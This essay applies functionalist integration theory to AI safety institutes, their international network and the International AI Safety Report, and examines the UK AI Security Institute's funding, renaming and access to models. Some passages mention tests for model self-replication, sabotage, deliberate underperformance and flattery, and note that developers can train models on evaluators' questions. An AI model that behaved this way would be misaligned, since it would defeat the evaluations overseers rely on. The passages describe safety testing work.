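# AI safety institutes and international scientific reports as a test of functionalism

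## The institutes, their network and the scientific reports

AI safety institutes are government technical bodies that test advanced AI models and study the risks those models pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Commission formed an international network of their institutes or nearest equivalent offices. Governments have also commissioned a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI. The network, the Report and the UN panel cannot order a government or a company to do anything.

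Functionalism is the political scientist David Mitrany's theory that peace and international authority grow from technical agencies doing specific jobs that states need done. If it applies here, the institutes, their network and the scientific reports could still be the first steps towards an international authority that states come to accept because its technical work has earned their trust. Authority here means that those who could ignore a body's findings or rules follow them anyway. A national institute may gain a good deal of authority at home, with its own ministers and with the companies whose models it tests. But Mitrany's theory is about how authority passes from states to an international body, so a strong British or American institute is not by itself evidence for it.

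### What the institutes test, and for whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments agreed on a description of the frontier in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published at the first AI summit. They included general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. This definition moves with the technology, so testing has no natural end. The signatories also argued that testing is needed because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

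An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan describe four kinds that the institutes typically run. Automated tests measure a model's abilities across many subjects. In red-teaming, experts try to provoke the model into harmful output or unsafe behaviour. Uplift studies measure how much further a person gets with the model's help than without it, for instance in planning an attack. Agent evaluations test AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

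None of these tests certifies a system as safe, and the UK institute has declined to call any system safe. The methods also have known weaknesses. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who point out that a developer can train a model on the questions an evaluator will ask, and that a small change to a product can alter its behaviour enough to make a recent result irrelevant. A minister who reads an evaluation therefore has to trust the people who ran it.

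Before release, a frontier model exists only on computers that its developer controls. After release, most outsiders can put questions to it but cannot see how the developer trained it. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to examine. Rishi Sunak, in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety. The proposed remedy was pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its public release. This requires the developer's consent unless a law compels access.

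Most governments have neither a frontier developer on their territory nor a team able to test such a developer's products. They have to rely on the company's word or on that of someone else who has had access. A functionalist would expect an international agency to grow out of this kind of need, since many states share it and few can meet it alone.

### Two products of Bletchley

Sunak's government convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, backed the declaration, as did the European Union. The summit had two practical results, and their memberships have differed ever since.

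On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met with the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and agreed on a testing plan, recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Governments would build their own capacity to evaluate models before and after deployment. They would share results, where safe, with other countries in which a model would be used, and would work towards common methods and, "in due course", common standards. China was not a party to the plan. Each government remained responsible, under its own law, for models developed within its borders, so the plan did not even formally transfer any responsibility to an international body.

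Britain's contribution was to launch its AI Safety Institute, which Kore and Dhawan trace to a taskforce that the government had set up in April 2023. They describe the American institute, which the US government announced the same November, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

The other product, a scientific report, had wider backing, including China's. As host, Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, promised to supply the secretariat, and provided for an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited Bengio's writers to summarising existing research on frontier AI, without making policy or regulatory recommendations. Sunak said the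 idea drew on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, but that panel belongs to its member governments, whereas a single government commissioned and staffed this report. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full version, under its current title, in January 2025, according to the notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

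Some participants at Bletchley wanted to go further, and the chair's summary lists proposals to turn voluntary commitments into law, make developers prove a model safe before deploying it, and let governments test models early in training. Participants agreed to discuss these again at the next summits, in South Korea and France. They could agree immediately only on the technical work of testing models and reviewing the science. A functionalist would call that the right place to start, but it also required participants to give up the least.

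### Seoul and San Francisco

The ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley met again at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 and signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that by then Japan and Singapore also had institutes and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit. The signatories declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and named steps that "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring accidents and harms, and exchanging evaluations or building them together. The UK government's press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, said that the network "will include" sharing information about models. The signed text, which was not binding, is the better guide to what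 states had accepted.

The network itself began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its membership did not quite match the Seoul list. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but took no seats of their own, although the European Commission sits for the EU; Kenya took a seat without having signed. In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations and set out four areas of work:

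- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, with joint exercises and some sharing of national results
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting a test
- help for countries in all regions to take part in the science

The members promised all this "in line with our mandates", which each government sets for its own institute. They gave the network no budget and no power to make rules.

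### Paris and Delhi

The French government deliberately changed the summit's title, calling its meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Laura Caroli describes a move from safety and risk to investment and adoption. More than 1,000 people attended. The summit's declaration (AI Action Summit, 2025) covers the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed it, including China.

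The United States and Britain, the two governments with the oldest institutes, did not sign the text, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. By CSIS's account, the United States objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to warn against "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported.

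Both governments stayed in the network after their refusals, so the refusals are weaker evidence about the institutes than the headlines suggested. They show how far the summits had moved away from the institutes' work. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits, preferring to work through existing commitments, including those at the UN.

New Delhi hosted another summit in February 2026. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) carries the names of 87 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, as well as the EU and a UN agency for farm development. Its seven themes include energy efficiency, skills and access to computing. Under the theme of security, the participants recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. They did not mention the institutes, the network or the Report.

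Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his address and urged other countries to build on American technology. AI companies in Delhi voluntarily promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that the official outcome omitted dangers delegates had discussed urgently in the corridors.

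Between Bletchley and Delhi, the number of signatories to the summit declarations roughly tripled, but the text no longer mentioned frontier testing. The testers continued to meet separately. The American centre hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, as NIST describes. There, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. A follower of Mitrany might welcome this cooperation among specialists away from the heads of government.

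### The bodies and their powers

The table lists the main bodies under their current names. The American body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

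| Present name | Founded | Parent | Members | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (first the AI Safety Institute) | November 2023 | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | United Kingdom | None over developers at its founding |
| CAISSI (first the US AI Safety Institute) | Announced November 2023 | NIST, in the US Department of Commerce | United States | None over developers at its founding |
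| EU AI Office, with a safety unit | 2024 | European Commission | European Union | Implements the EU's AI Act |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | November 2024 | None; the UK coordinates | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned November 2023 | UK government, which provides the secretariat | Chair, expert writers and an advisory panel from participating countries | None; makes no policy recommendations |
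| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | UN General Assembly | Independent experts | None; its first report makes no policy recommendations |

Among the network's other members, Canada and Singapore have kept "AI Safety Institute" in their bodies' titles, while the French body is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Kore and Dhawan observe that such institutes generally lack regulatory power, though this varies by jurisdiction. The exception in the table is the EU's office, whose powers come from legislation. The EU could make binding law for its members long before anyone tested a frontier model, so the office's powers are weak evidence that good testing leads to authority.

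No established school interprets these bodies through Mitrany's theory, and no published work appears to apply it to the network. Kore and Dhawan raise a related question, whether the institutes will "develop regulatory teeth", but mostly about national institutes. They also report a suspicion that governments may instead use the institutes to delay or avoid stricter regulation. If that suspicion is right, a good record of technical work could make a binding authority less likely, because governments could point to that work instead.

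The people who run the scientific bodies have made an argument much like Mitrany's without calling it functionalism. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. When they presented its first report, they said it makes no policy recommendations because they wanted the panel to keep strictly to the evidence and feared its work would otherwise become politicised, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded. They were betting that governments that agree on little else will keep using a body that sticks to its technical job.

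## Functionalist theory and the tests it sets

Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, set out the functionalist argument in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. Plans for the postwar order were common at the time, and many internationalists wanted states to give up at least some of their political powers to a global organisation or a world state (Rosenboim 2013). Mitrany doubted that states would ever agree to this directly, so he looked for a route that did not require it.

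### From a shared need to a shared loyalty

In Mitrany's theory, cooperation begins with a need that several countries share and none can meet alone. His examples included railways, shipping and aviation. Trains that cross a continent need compatible track and timetables, whatever the governments along the line think of one another.

The governments concerned then set up an agency for that need only, and its task determines its form. A railway agency might cover one continent, a shipping agency the countries that trade by sea, and an aviation agency the whole world. They need not share members, rules or a headquarters. Each has only the powers its task requires, so a state that joins might give up control of railway timetables but keep the rest of its sovereignty.

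If the agency produces results, the people who depend on its service gain an interest in keeping it. Officials from different countries get used to solving problems together, which makes the next agency easier to propose. Eventually citizens look to these agencies for things they once expected from their own governments, and they transfer some of their loyalty too. Borders remain but matter less. War becomes harder to start because it would wreck services that both sides rely on.

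Mitrany's theory depends mostly on its last steps. Hardly anyone disputes that states with a common practical need can run a joint agency, as they have done with the Universal Postal Union since 1874. But people can value an international postal service for generations without feeling any loyalty to the postal union. For the theory to hold, success at one task has to change what governments and their citizens will accept on another.

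### The federalist alternative

Federalists such as the Italian Altiero Spinelli wanted to start with a constitution that divided powers between a union and its member states and created a parliament and courts. The union would take up practical work afterwards. Mitrany objected partly on tactical grounds, because negotiators would have to settle the most divisive question, who governs whom, before anyone had gained anything from the union. He also feared that a European federation would repeat the rivalry of nation states on a larger scale, since it would have a frontier of its own, whereas an agency built around a need can admit any country that shares it.

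In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) complained that reformers would rather fight over a theory than work together on a problem. He denied having a theory himself and said, "I represent an anxiety."

The federalists answered, with good reason, that an agency whose authority rests only on a good record has no recourse when a powerful member ignores it, whereas voters can remove a parliament and courts can enforce a constitution. Experts who run a service well may also escape control by the people they serve. The governments at Bletchley followed Mitrany's order and so took on this weakness too.

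### Haas and the politics of spillover

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, accepted much of Mitrany's argument but thought it needed more politics. His evidence came from the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries ran their coal and steel industries under common institutions. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he treated the Community as an organisation that could redirect the loyalties and expectations of political actors. In Mitrany's scheme, experts solve a problem and the public comes to appreciate the solution. Haas looked instead at firms, trade unions, parties and officials pursuing their own interests. Some of them discover that a common institution serves them better than their national government does.

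This revision became known as neofunctionalism. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, list its main departures from Mitrany. Neofunctionalists thought that common institutions and organised interests have their own influence, while Mitrany thought that the task shapes the organisation. They studied regions, while Mitrany set no territorial limit. They also paid more attention to changes in elite attitudes than in popular support.

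Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and activities towards a new centre, whose institutions have or demand jurisdiction over the existing states. Leon Lindberg, the other early theorist of the school, left loyalties out of his definition and added the delegation of decisions to central bodies. His version is easier to apply to AI testing, because people are unlikely to feel loyal to a network of evaluators, though a minister or a company might well come to expect answers from one.

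Haas's central concept was spillover, the process by which cooperation on one task creates a need or pressure for cooperation on another. Later writers distinguished three kinds by the source of the pressure.

- Functional spillover comes from the tasks themselves. A common market in coal and steel works badly if each country sets its own transport policy, because the raw materials have to move. Niemann and Schmitter give a later example: once European states planned to drop controls at their internal borders, they needed common rules on visas and asylum, since a person admitted by one state could travel on to the others.
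- Political spillover comes from national elites. Interest groups move part of their lobbying to the level where decisions now happen and, if they benefit, press for more. Lindberg added the effect on civil servants, thousands of whom met regularly in European working groups and grew used to looking for joint solutions.
- Cultivated spillover comes from the staff of the common institution, who have an interest in its growth. They broker deals in which each government concedes something on one matter and gains on another. Haas contrasted this with ordinary diplomacy, in which the most reluctant government tends to set the limit.

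Functional spillover requires a task that cannot succeed in isolation, and someone who notices the problem and finds it pressing. Political spillover requires groups with something to gain. Cultivated spillover requires the common body to have staff who answer to it and not to one of its members.

### Coal and steel, an army and the atom

Jean Monnet, the French planner behind the Coal and Steel Community, wanted above all to end the antagonism between France and Germany. *Euroopan integraation teknokraattista perintöä etsimässä* (Vähä-Sipilä, 2001), a Finnish study of Monnet, places his thought between Mitrany's functionalism and Spinelli's federalism. Coal and steel suited Monnet's purpose because no country could fight a major war without them. *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005), a survey of Haas's work, notes that both industries were also in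 decline, so governments faced painful adjustments that a joint scheme could ease. Monnet also had the support of the United States.

In 1951, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community. Haas found that civil servants representing their own governments kept having to harmonise policies to make the integrated industries work, whether or not they believed in a united Europe. By 1958 the six states had founded the European Economic Community, which covered trade in general, and they completed its customs union ahead of schedule.

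The same six countries failed to integrate their defence. The French government proposed a European army in October 1950, a few months after the coal and steel plan, and the six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. The French National Assembly ended the project in August 1954. *E.B・ハースの統合論*, a Japanese study of Haas's theory, recounts how the political scientist Takehiko Kamo cited this failure as evidence against the idea that integration spreads automatically from economics to politics. Kamo called defence and strategy the "hardware" of politics and welfare and aid its "software", and argued that cooperation on software does not easily replace hardware.

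The comparison is unusually useful because the countries and the period were the same. Much of the difference lay in what governments had to give up. A government can still run its country after a steel producer loses a dispute before a common authority, but a government that cannot command its own army has lost something close to the core of statehood. Interests also differed. Coal and steel firms, their workers and their customers could expect gains or compensation from a common market, while a common army had few comparable beneficiaries. The army also required the French to accept German soldiers less than a decade after the occupation. Two cases cannot separate these causes, but none of them has much to do with how well the earlier body had performed.

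The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, falls somewhere between the two. The six founded it alongside the Economic Community, and neofunctionalists counted both as spillover from coal and steel. Monnet and others had expected a great deal from it, because nuclear power was new, expensive and apparently beyond the means of a single European country. Euratom did take on research and the inspection of nuclear materials, but member governments kept their main reactor programmes in national hands, and France's was tied to its effort to build a bomb. Nuclear power is a closer parallel to frontier AI than coal is, because it is an advanced technology with civilian and military uses. In Euratom's case, a shared technical need produced a lasting agency but not the wider authority its founders had hoped for.

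The Coal and Steel Community is also an awkward precedent for the AI bodies. Its members gave a common authority some supranational powers at the start, before it had done anything to justify them. According to *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* (Rosamond, 2005), Haas later identified exposing a sector to supranational control in this way as the key to provoking spillover. If he was right, good technical work may extend an existing authority but not create one, and the network has no such authority.

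### Haas's doubts

In 1958 Haas thought spillover was more or less automatic, and he expected a political community in Europe before the end of the Economic Community's twelve-year transition period. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from the Community's meetings, in what became known as the empty chair crisis, and blocked the planned move towards majority voting. The crisis showed that one determined leader could stop a process that was supposed to be driven by interests and practical needs.

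Haas revised the theory in a new preface of 1968, where he regretted neglecting national feeling and gave more room to what he called dramatic political actors. He also narrowed the theory's range, writing that it could explain the growth of new political communities only among industrialised countries with strong interest groups and parties and with leaders who competed under democratic constitutions. In the 1970s he twice declared the theory obsolescent in print. Haas (1976), in *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, concluded that governments' efforts to cope with an increasingly complex industrial world were unlikely to produce any "final" set of regional institutions.

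Interest in the theory returned when European integration sped up again in the mid-1980s. Shortly before his death, Haas wrote that the tradition was no longer obsolescent. Ruggie and colleagues nonetheless see a lasting obstacle in politicisation, the process by which a technical matter becomes a subject of open conflict between parties or nations. Officials and lobbyists can extend a common task while few voters are watching, but this method stops working once parties can win or lose elections over the task.

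Philippe Schmitter, a student of Haas who still supported the theory, dropped the claim that spillover is automatic and named other possible outcomes. In "spill-around", governments create more and more specialised bodies but keep each strictly intergovernmental. In "build-up", they give an existing body more authority without widening its remit. In "muddle-about", they keep cooperating without changing the institutions, and in "spill-back", they withdraw from earlier commitments. The creation of a network, a scientific report and a UN panel within a few years could be the start of spillover, but formally it looks more like spill-around.

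### Evidence from outside Europe

The AI bodies span more than one region, so Haas's work on global organisations is in some ways the better guide. In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964) he examined the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions. The ILO was a promising case because it had a long history, a specific task and a structure that gives employers and trade unions seats beside governments. Haas coded the record of more than 40 years of labour conventions and found few of the effects the theory predicted.

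Ruggie (2008), in an introduction co-written with three colleagues for a reissue of *Beyond the nation state*, explains that the ILO developed a meaningful body of labour law, but its members lacked common aims. This left its leaders little room for initiative, and agreement settled at what the political scientist Robert Cox called the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services". An organisation can therefore last for decades and do useful work without leading to anything larger. Haas found the same in most of the other fields he examined and called such cooperation "encapsulated".

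Sewell's *Functionalism and World Politics* (1966) applied the theory to four UN bodies that finance economic development: the World Bank, the International Finance Corporation, the International Development Association and the UN Special Fund. The World Bank came first, and the other three followed between 1956 and 1960, each with a related task, which seems to fit Mitrany's theory. But much of the pressure for them came from a political dispute. Poorer countries had campaigned for a large UN fund that would provide capital on easy terms and give them an equal say. The richer countries, which would have paid for it, first agreed to a Special Fund limited mainly to surveys and other preparatory work. They then placed cheap loans under the World Bank, where votes depend largely on contributions. This struggle over money and control explains the new agencies at least as well as the success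 of the Bank's earlier work does.

### Can technical work be kept apart from politics?

Critics often raise two objections to functionalism together, although the objections point to different conclusions. The first is that no clear line separates technical from political matters. Experts who set a standard also decide who will bear the cost of meeting it. In AI testing, somebody has to choose which dangers to examine first and how much risk is acceptable, and no measurement can settle either question. Ruggie and his co-authors note in the introduction that many scholars have abandoned the distinction for this reason.

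The other objection accepts that there is a line but holds that cooperation cannot cross it. Stanley Hoffmann, Haas's most persistent critic, distinguished the "low" politics of economic and social coordination from the "high" politics of national interest and security. He argued that states might cooperate extensively on low politics without becoming more willing to cooperate on high politics.

Functionalists can answer that separating technical tasks from politics is a matter of degree and partly of skill. Haas expected cooperation to go further on tasks that are more separable from national power and status. Ruggie later worked for UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, and recalled using Haas's ideas to loosen the link between the technical side of an issue and its effects on power and on who gets what. By his account, the results included the UN's Millennium Development Goals and a voluntary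 corporate responsibility scheme that more than 3,500 companies and civil society groups had joined. Functionalists can also cite the euro against Hoffmann. European governments adopted a common currency after repeatedly rejecting the idea as too great an intrusion on sovereignty.

These replies show that the line can move, but they are of little use for prediction. If every success is attributed to good separation and every failure to a task being too close to national power, no evidence could count against the theory. Researchers therefore have to judge how separable a task is before they see how cooperation turns out. This is difficult for frontier AI. Testing whether a model can help someone attack a computer network is a safety check on a product, but a government can also learn from the result what the model could do for its own intelligence service. Because the same test serves both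 purposes, a body's work can move from low to high politics without any change in method.

### Six tests

The table lists six developments to expect, based on Mitrany's sequence and Haas's additions, if the institutes, their network and the scientific reports are moving towards international authority. Each observation that counts for functionalism requires whoever is cooperating to give something up or take a risk, because governments and companies can praise a technical body without doing either.

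| Test | Would count for functionalism | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Companies or governments give a common body unreleased models or unpublished results that they could have withheld | They give access only to a chosen national institute, or share only what is already public |
| Common method | Members replace their own tests with an agreed one and rely on each other's results | Members endorse joint guidance and go on testing as before |
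| Uptake | A government or company changes a decision because of a common finding, even though the change is costly | Decision-makers cite the findings when they agree with them and otherwise ignore them |
| Extension to new tasks | Members give the body a further task because its earlier work created the need | Its remit shrinks, or new tasks go to separate bodies for unrelated reasons |
| Delegation beyond national control | States transfer money, staff or decisions that no single member can take back | Each member keeps its own veto and budget, and one member's ministry supplies the staff |
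| Survival of a change of government | A new government with different priorities continues the shared work | A new government withdraws, or stops sharing while remaining a member |

Access and common method test the early part of Mitrany's sequence, in which an agency gets what it needs to do its job and its members learn to work together. Uptake comes closest to authority. It needs a separate test because, as Haas argued in his later work, even knowledge that experts agree on makes no difference until governments want it and acknowledge it. A scientific body can therefore succeed completely on its own terms and still fail the test of uptake, a problem familiar from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

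Delegation is the most demanding test and the easiest to check, since it is usually recorded in a treaty or a budget. But Haas warned against judging an organisation by its founding texts. A formally weak council may advance integration if its members habitually look for solutions, and a strong charter can remain unused. The members' conduct is therefore better evidence than the network's modest mission statement.

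Extension and survival are easy to misread. A longer list of activities is not evidence of spillover if political bargaining produced it, as Sewell's cases suggest. A body's name is also a poor guide to its survival, because a new government may rename it without changing its work, or stop the work while keeping the name. Even an open breach may stop extension only temporarily. De Gaulle's boycott halted the European Community's growth for a time, but its tasks and powers later expanded far beyond their 1965 level.

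Functionalism also predicts that access, common methods and uptake will come before delegation and help to bring it about. Powers that a legislature grants in advance, like those of the EU's AI Office, therefore do not count as support for the theory. Even when events follow the predicted order, something else may have caused the delegation, such as the interests of powerful states.

Haas also did not say how long any of this should take. The Economic Community was founded about five and a half years after the Coal and Steel Community began work. The AI network is two years old, so the absence of delegation is weak evidence against functionalism so far. Failure on access or survival would be more serious, because the later steps depend on both. Since the theory has no deadline, its defenders can always ask for more time, so the direction in which the network is changing is more informative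 than how far it has come.

### When a strong national agency counts against the theory

A national institute's success may even be one reason an international project makes no progress. Mitrany's sequence starts from a need that a state cannot meet alone, and a government with an excellent institute has less of that need. Its partners may too, if the institute shares its findings with them. They would then depend on one state's agency and on that state's willingness to keep sharing. This would give the state some international influence but would not create an international authority.

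Haas's mechanisms can also work against international cooperation. Companies and officials focus their efforts where decisions are made. A developer that has a confidential relationship with one national institute has reason to protect that relationship from a common body, which would have more members and more ways to leak. A national institute may also gain standing by moving closer to its country's security services. Its work then becomes harder to separate from national power, which by Haas's reasoning should make cooperation more difficult.

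Strong national institutes could also help international cooperation. Governments cannot pool expertise that none of them has, and a common body staffed by weak national offices would have little to offer. *Experiments in international administration* (2015) recounts that James Arthur Salter, a British official whose ideas influenced Mitrany, favoured international advisory bodies in which experts remained connected to their national ministries. Strong national institutes could supply the experts for such a system. Companies might also tire of facing a different test in every country and ask for a single one. Scholars who built on Haas's work saw something like this in the European Community, where firms came to prefer one set of rules to fifteen.

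Whether a national institute's growth supports functionalism therefore depends on how the institute uses its strength. Growth supports the theory if the institute sends unpublished results abroad, accepts a partner's test in place of its own, or lends staff to a common body that it does not direct. If its budget and access grow but its exchanges with other countries do not, authority is remaining at the national level.

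## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg calls Britain's AI Security Institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If any national body can gain authority through good testing, this one should have.

### From taskforce to the prime minister's department

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to the institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor from outside the civil service, as its chair. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

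The AI Security Institute began by hiring, since few civil servants could examine a frontier model. Its *Updates on AISI's work* list 23 new researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024. Pre-deployment testing had begun by February. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute brought top technical people into government despite paying less than private companies.

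The autumn 2026 Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives these totals but no separate figure for the institute.

No Act of Parliament created the institute, so ministers can move, rename or close it without asking Parliament. Andy Burnham moved it in July 2026, in his first week as prime minister, when he abolished the science ministry. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the institute went to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, while work on AI adoption went to the business department. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it under the old ministry.

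The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister. Burnham also launched a separate AI Taskforce that month under Lord Vallance, as the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) records. In September he made Jade Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

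The institute has therefore survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, a change of prime minister in 2026 and the end of its parent ministry. Burnham praised Sunak for founding it and called it "a global asset" in a parliamentary hearing that the Labour MP Liam Byrne transcribed (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute clearly passes the test of survival at national level, but the test is easy because a new government has little reason to abolish a body with no power over companies.

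### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that "Security" better described the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth.

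Kyle presented the change as part of the government's growth policy. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he argued that Britain could not have the economic benefits of AI without mitigating its risks.

At the founding in 2023, Sunak's ministers had said that the institute would study social harms such as bias and misinformation as well as extreme risks, but Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that bias and free speech were now outside its focus. The magazine connected this change with Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration the same week, and suspected that Labour was following the United States towards innovation with little regulation. But one of Britain's complaints in Paris was that the declaration neglected national security, and that concern fits the institute's new name at least as well as the magazine's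 explanation does.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, used its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* to object to the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The group expected the government to turn its attention to using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

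The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, interprets the renaming in the opposite way. Its *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. Readers can compare the work itself using the institute's list of updates.

| Field | Before 14 February 2025 | Since then |
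|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Cyber, chemical, biological and agent tests | The same fields, with longer and harder cyber tests |
| Loss of control | Plans for "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting | Tests of self-replication, sabotage and deliberate underperformance; a £27 million alignment fund with outside partners |
| Influence on people | A study of whether people want AI to seem human | Studies of political persuasion, voters' use of chatbots and flattery by models |
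| Crime | No separate publications | Work on fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated child abuse images |
| Wider society | A call for grant applications | 20 grants awarded; a pilot study of productivity at work |

None of the updates from before the renaming was about bias or free speech, so the government dropped a stated commitment more than existing work. Research on loss of control, the risk most associated with the word "safety", grew considerably. Kyle's statement itself cited the International AI Safety Report on the dangers of systems without people directing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Work on persuasion also continued, and *Science* published one of the studies in December 2025.

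The OECD's description therefore fits the institute's work better than Computing's does. But AI Now was right that the institute's partners had changed. The institute now works with the Home Office, the defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency. By Haas's reasoning, such ties make international cooperation harder.

### How the institute gets models

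The institute still has no legal power to demand an unreleased model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. A company can refuse access, or limit which version the testers see and how long they have to test it. For example, it can withhold the version without safeguards, which evaluators need to measure the model's underlying capabilities.

In practice, the large developers have usually agreed to cooperate. The institute reported voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and partnered with Microsoft in May 2026. The British and American institutes also share access and run some tests jointly under a 2024 agreement. By December 2025 the British institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, which it could not have done if companies had often refused.

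The institute needs no such permission to test models with published weights. In July 2026 it found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the larger jumps that closed models had made since February. Kyle had promised that the institute would test models from any country, "open or closed", but it can test closed models only with their developers' help.

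The institute tells developers about weaknesses it finds, ideally in time to fix them before release. It also briefs ministers and publishes some results, and Kyle promised to share the research with allies. Developers can also influence what is published. At the November 2026 hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator he did not name had published about the company.

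### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official said this was partly because "they're American companies", and that the US government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Stan also reports that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

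Anthropic appears to have complied. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only certain American organisations could use the model. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

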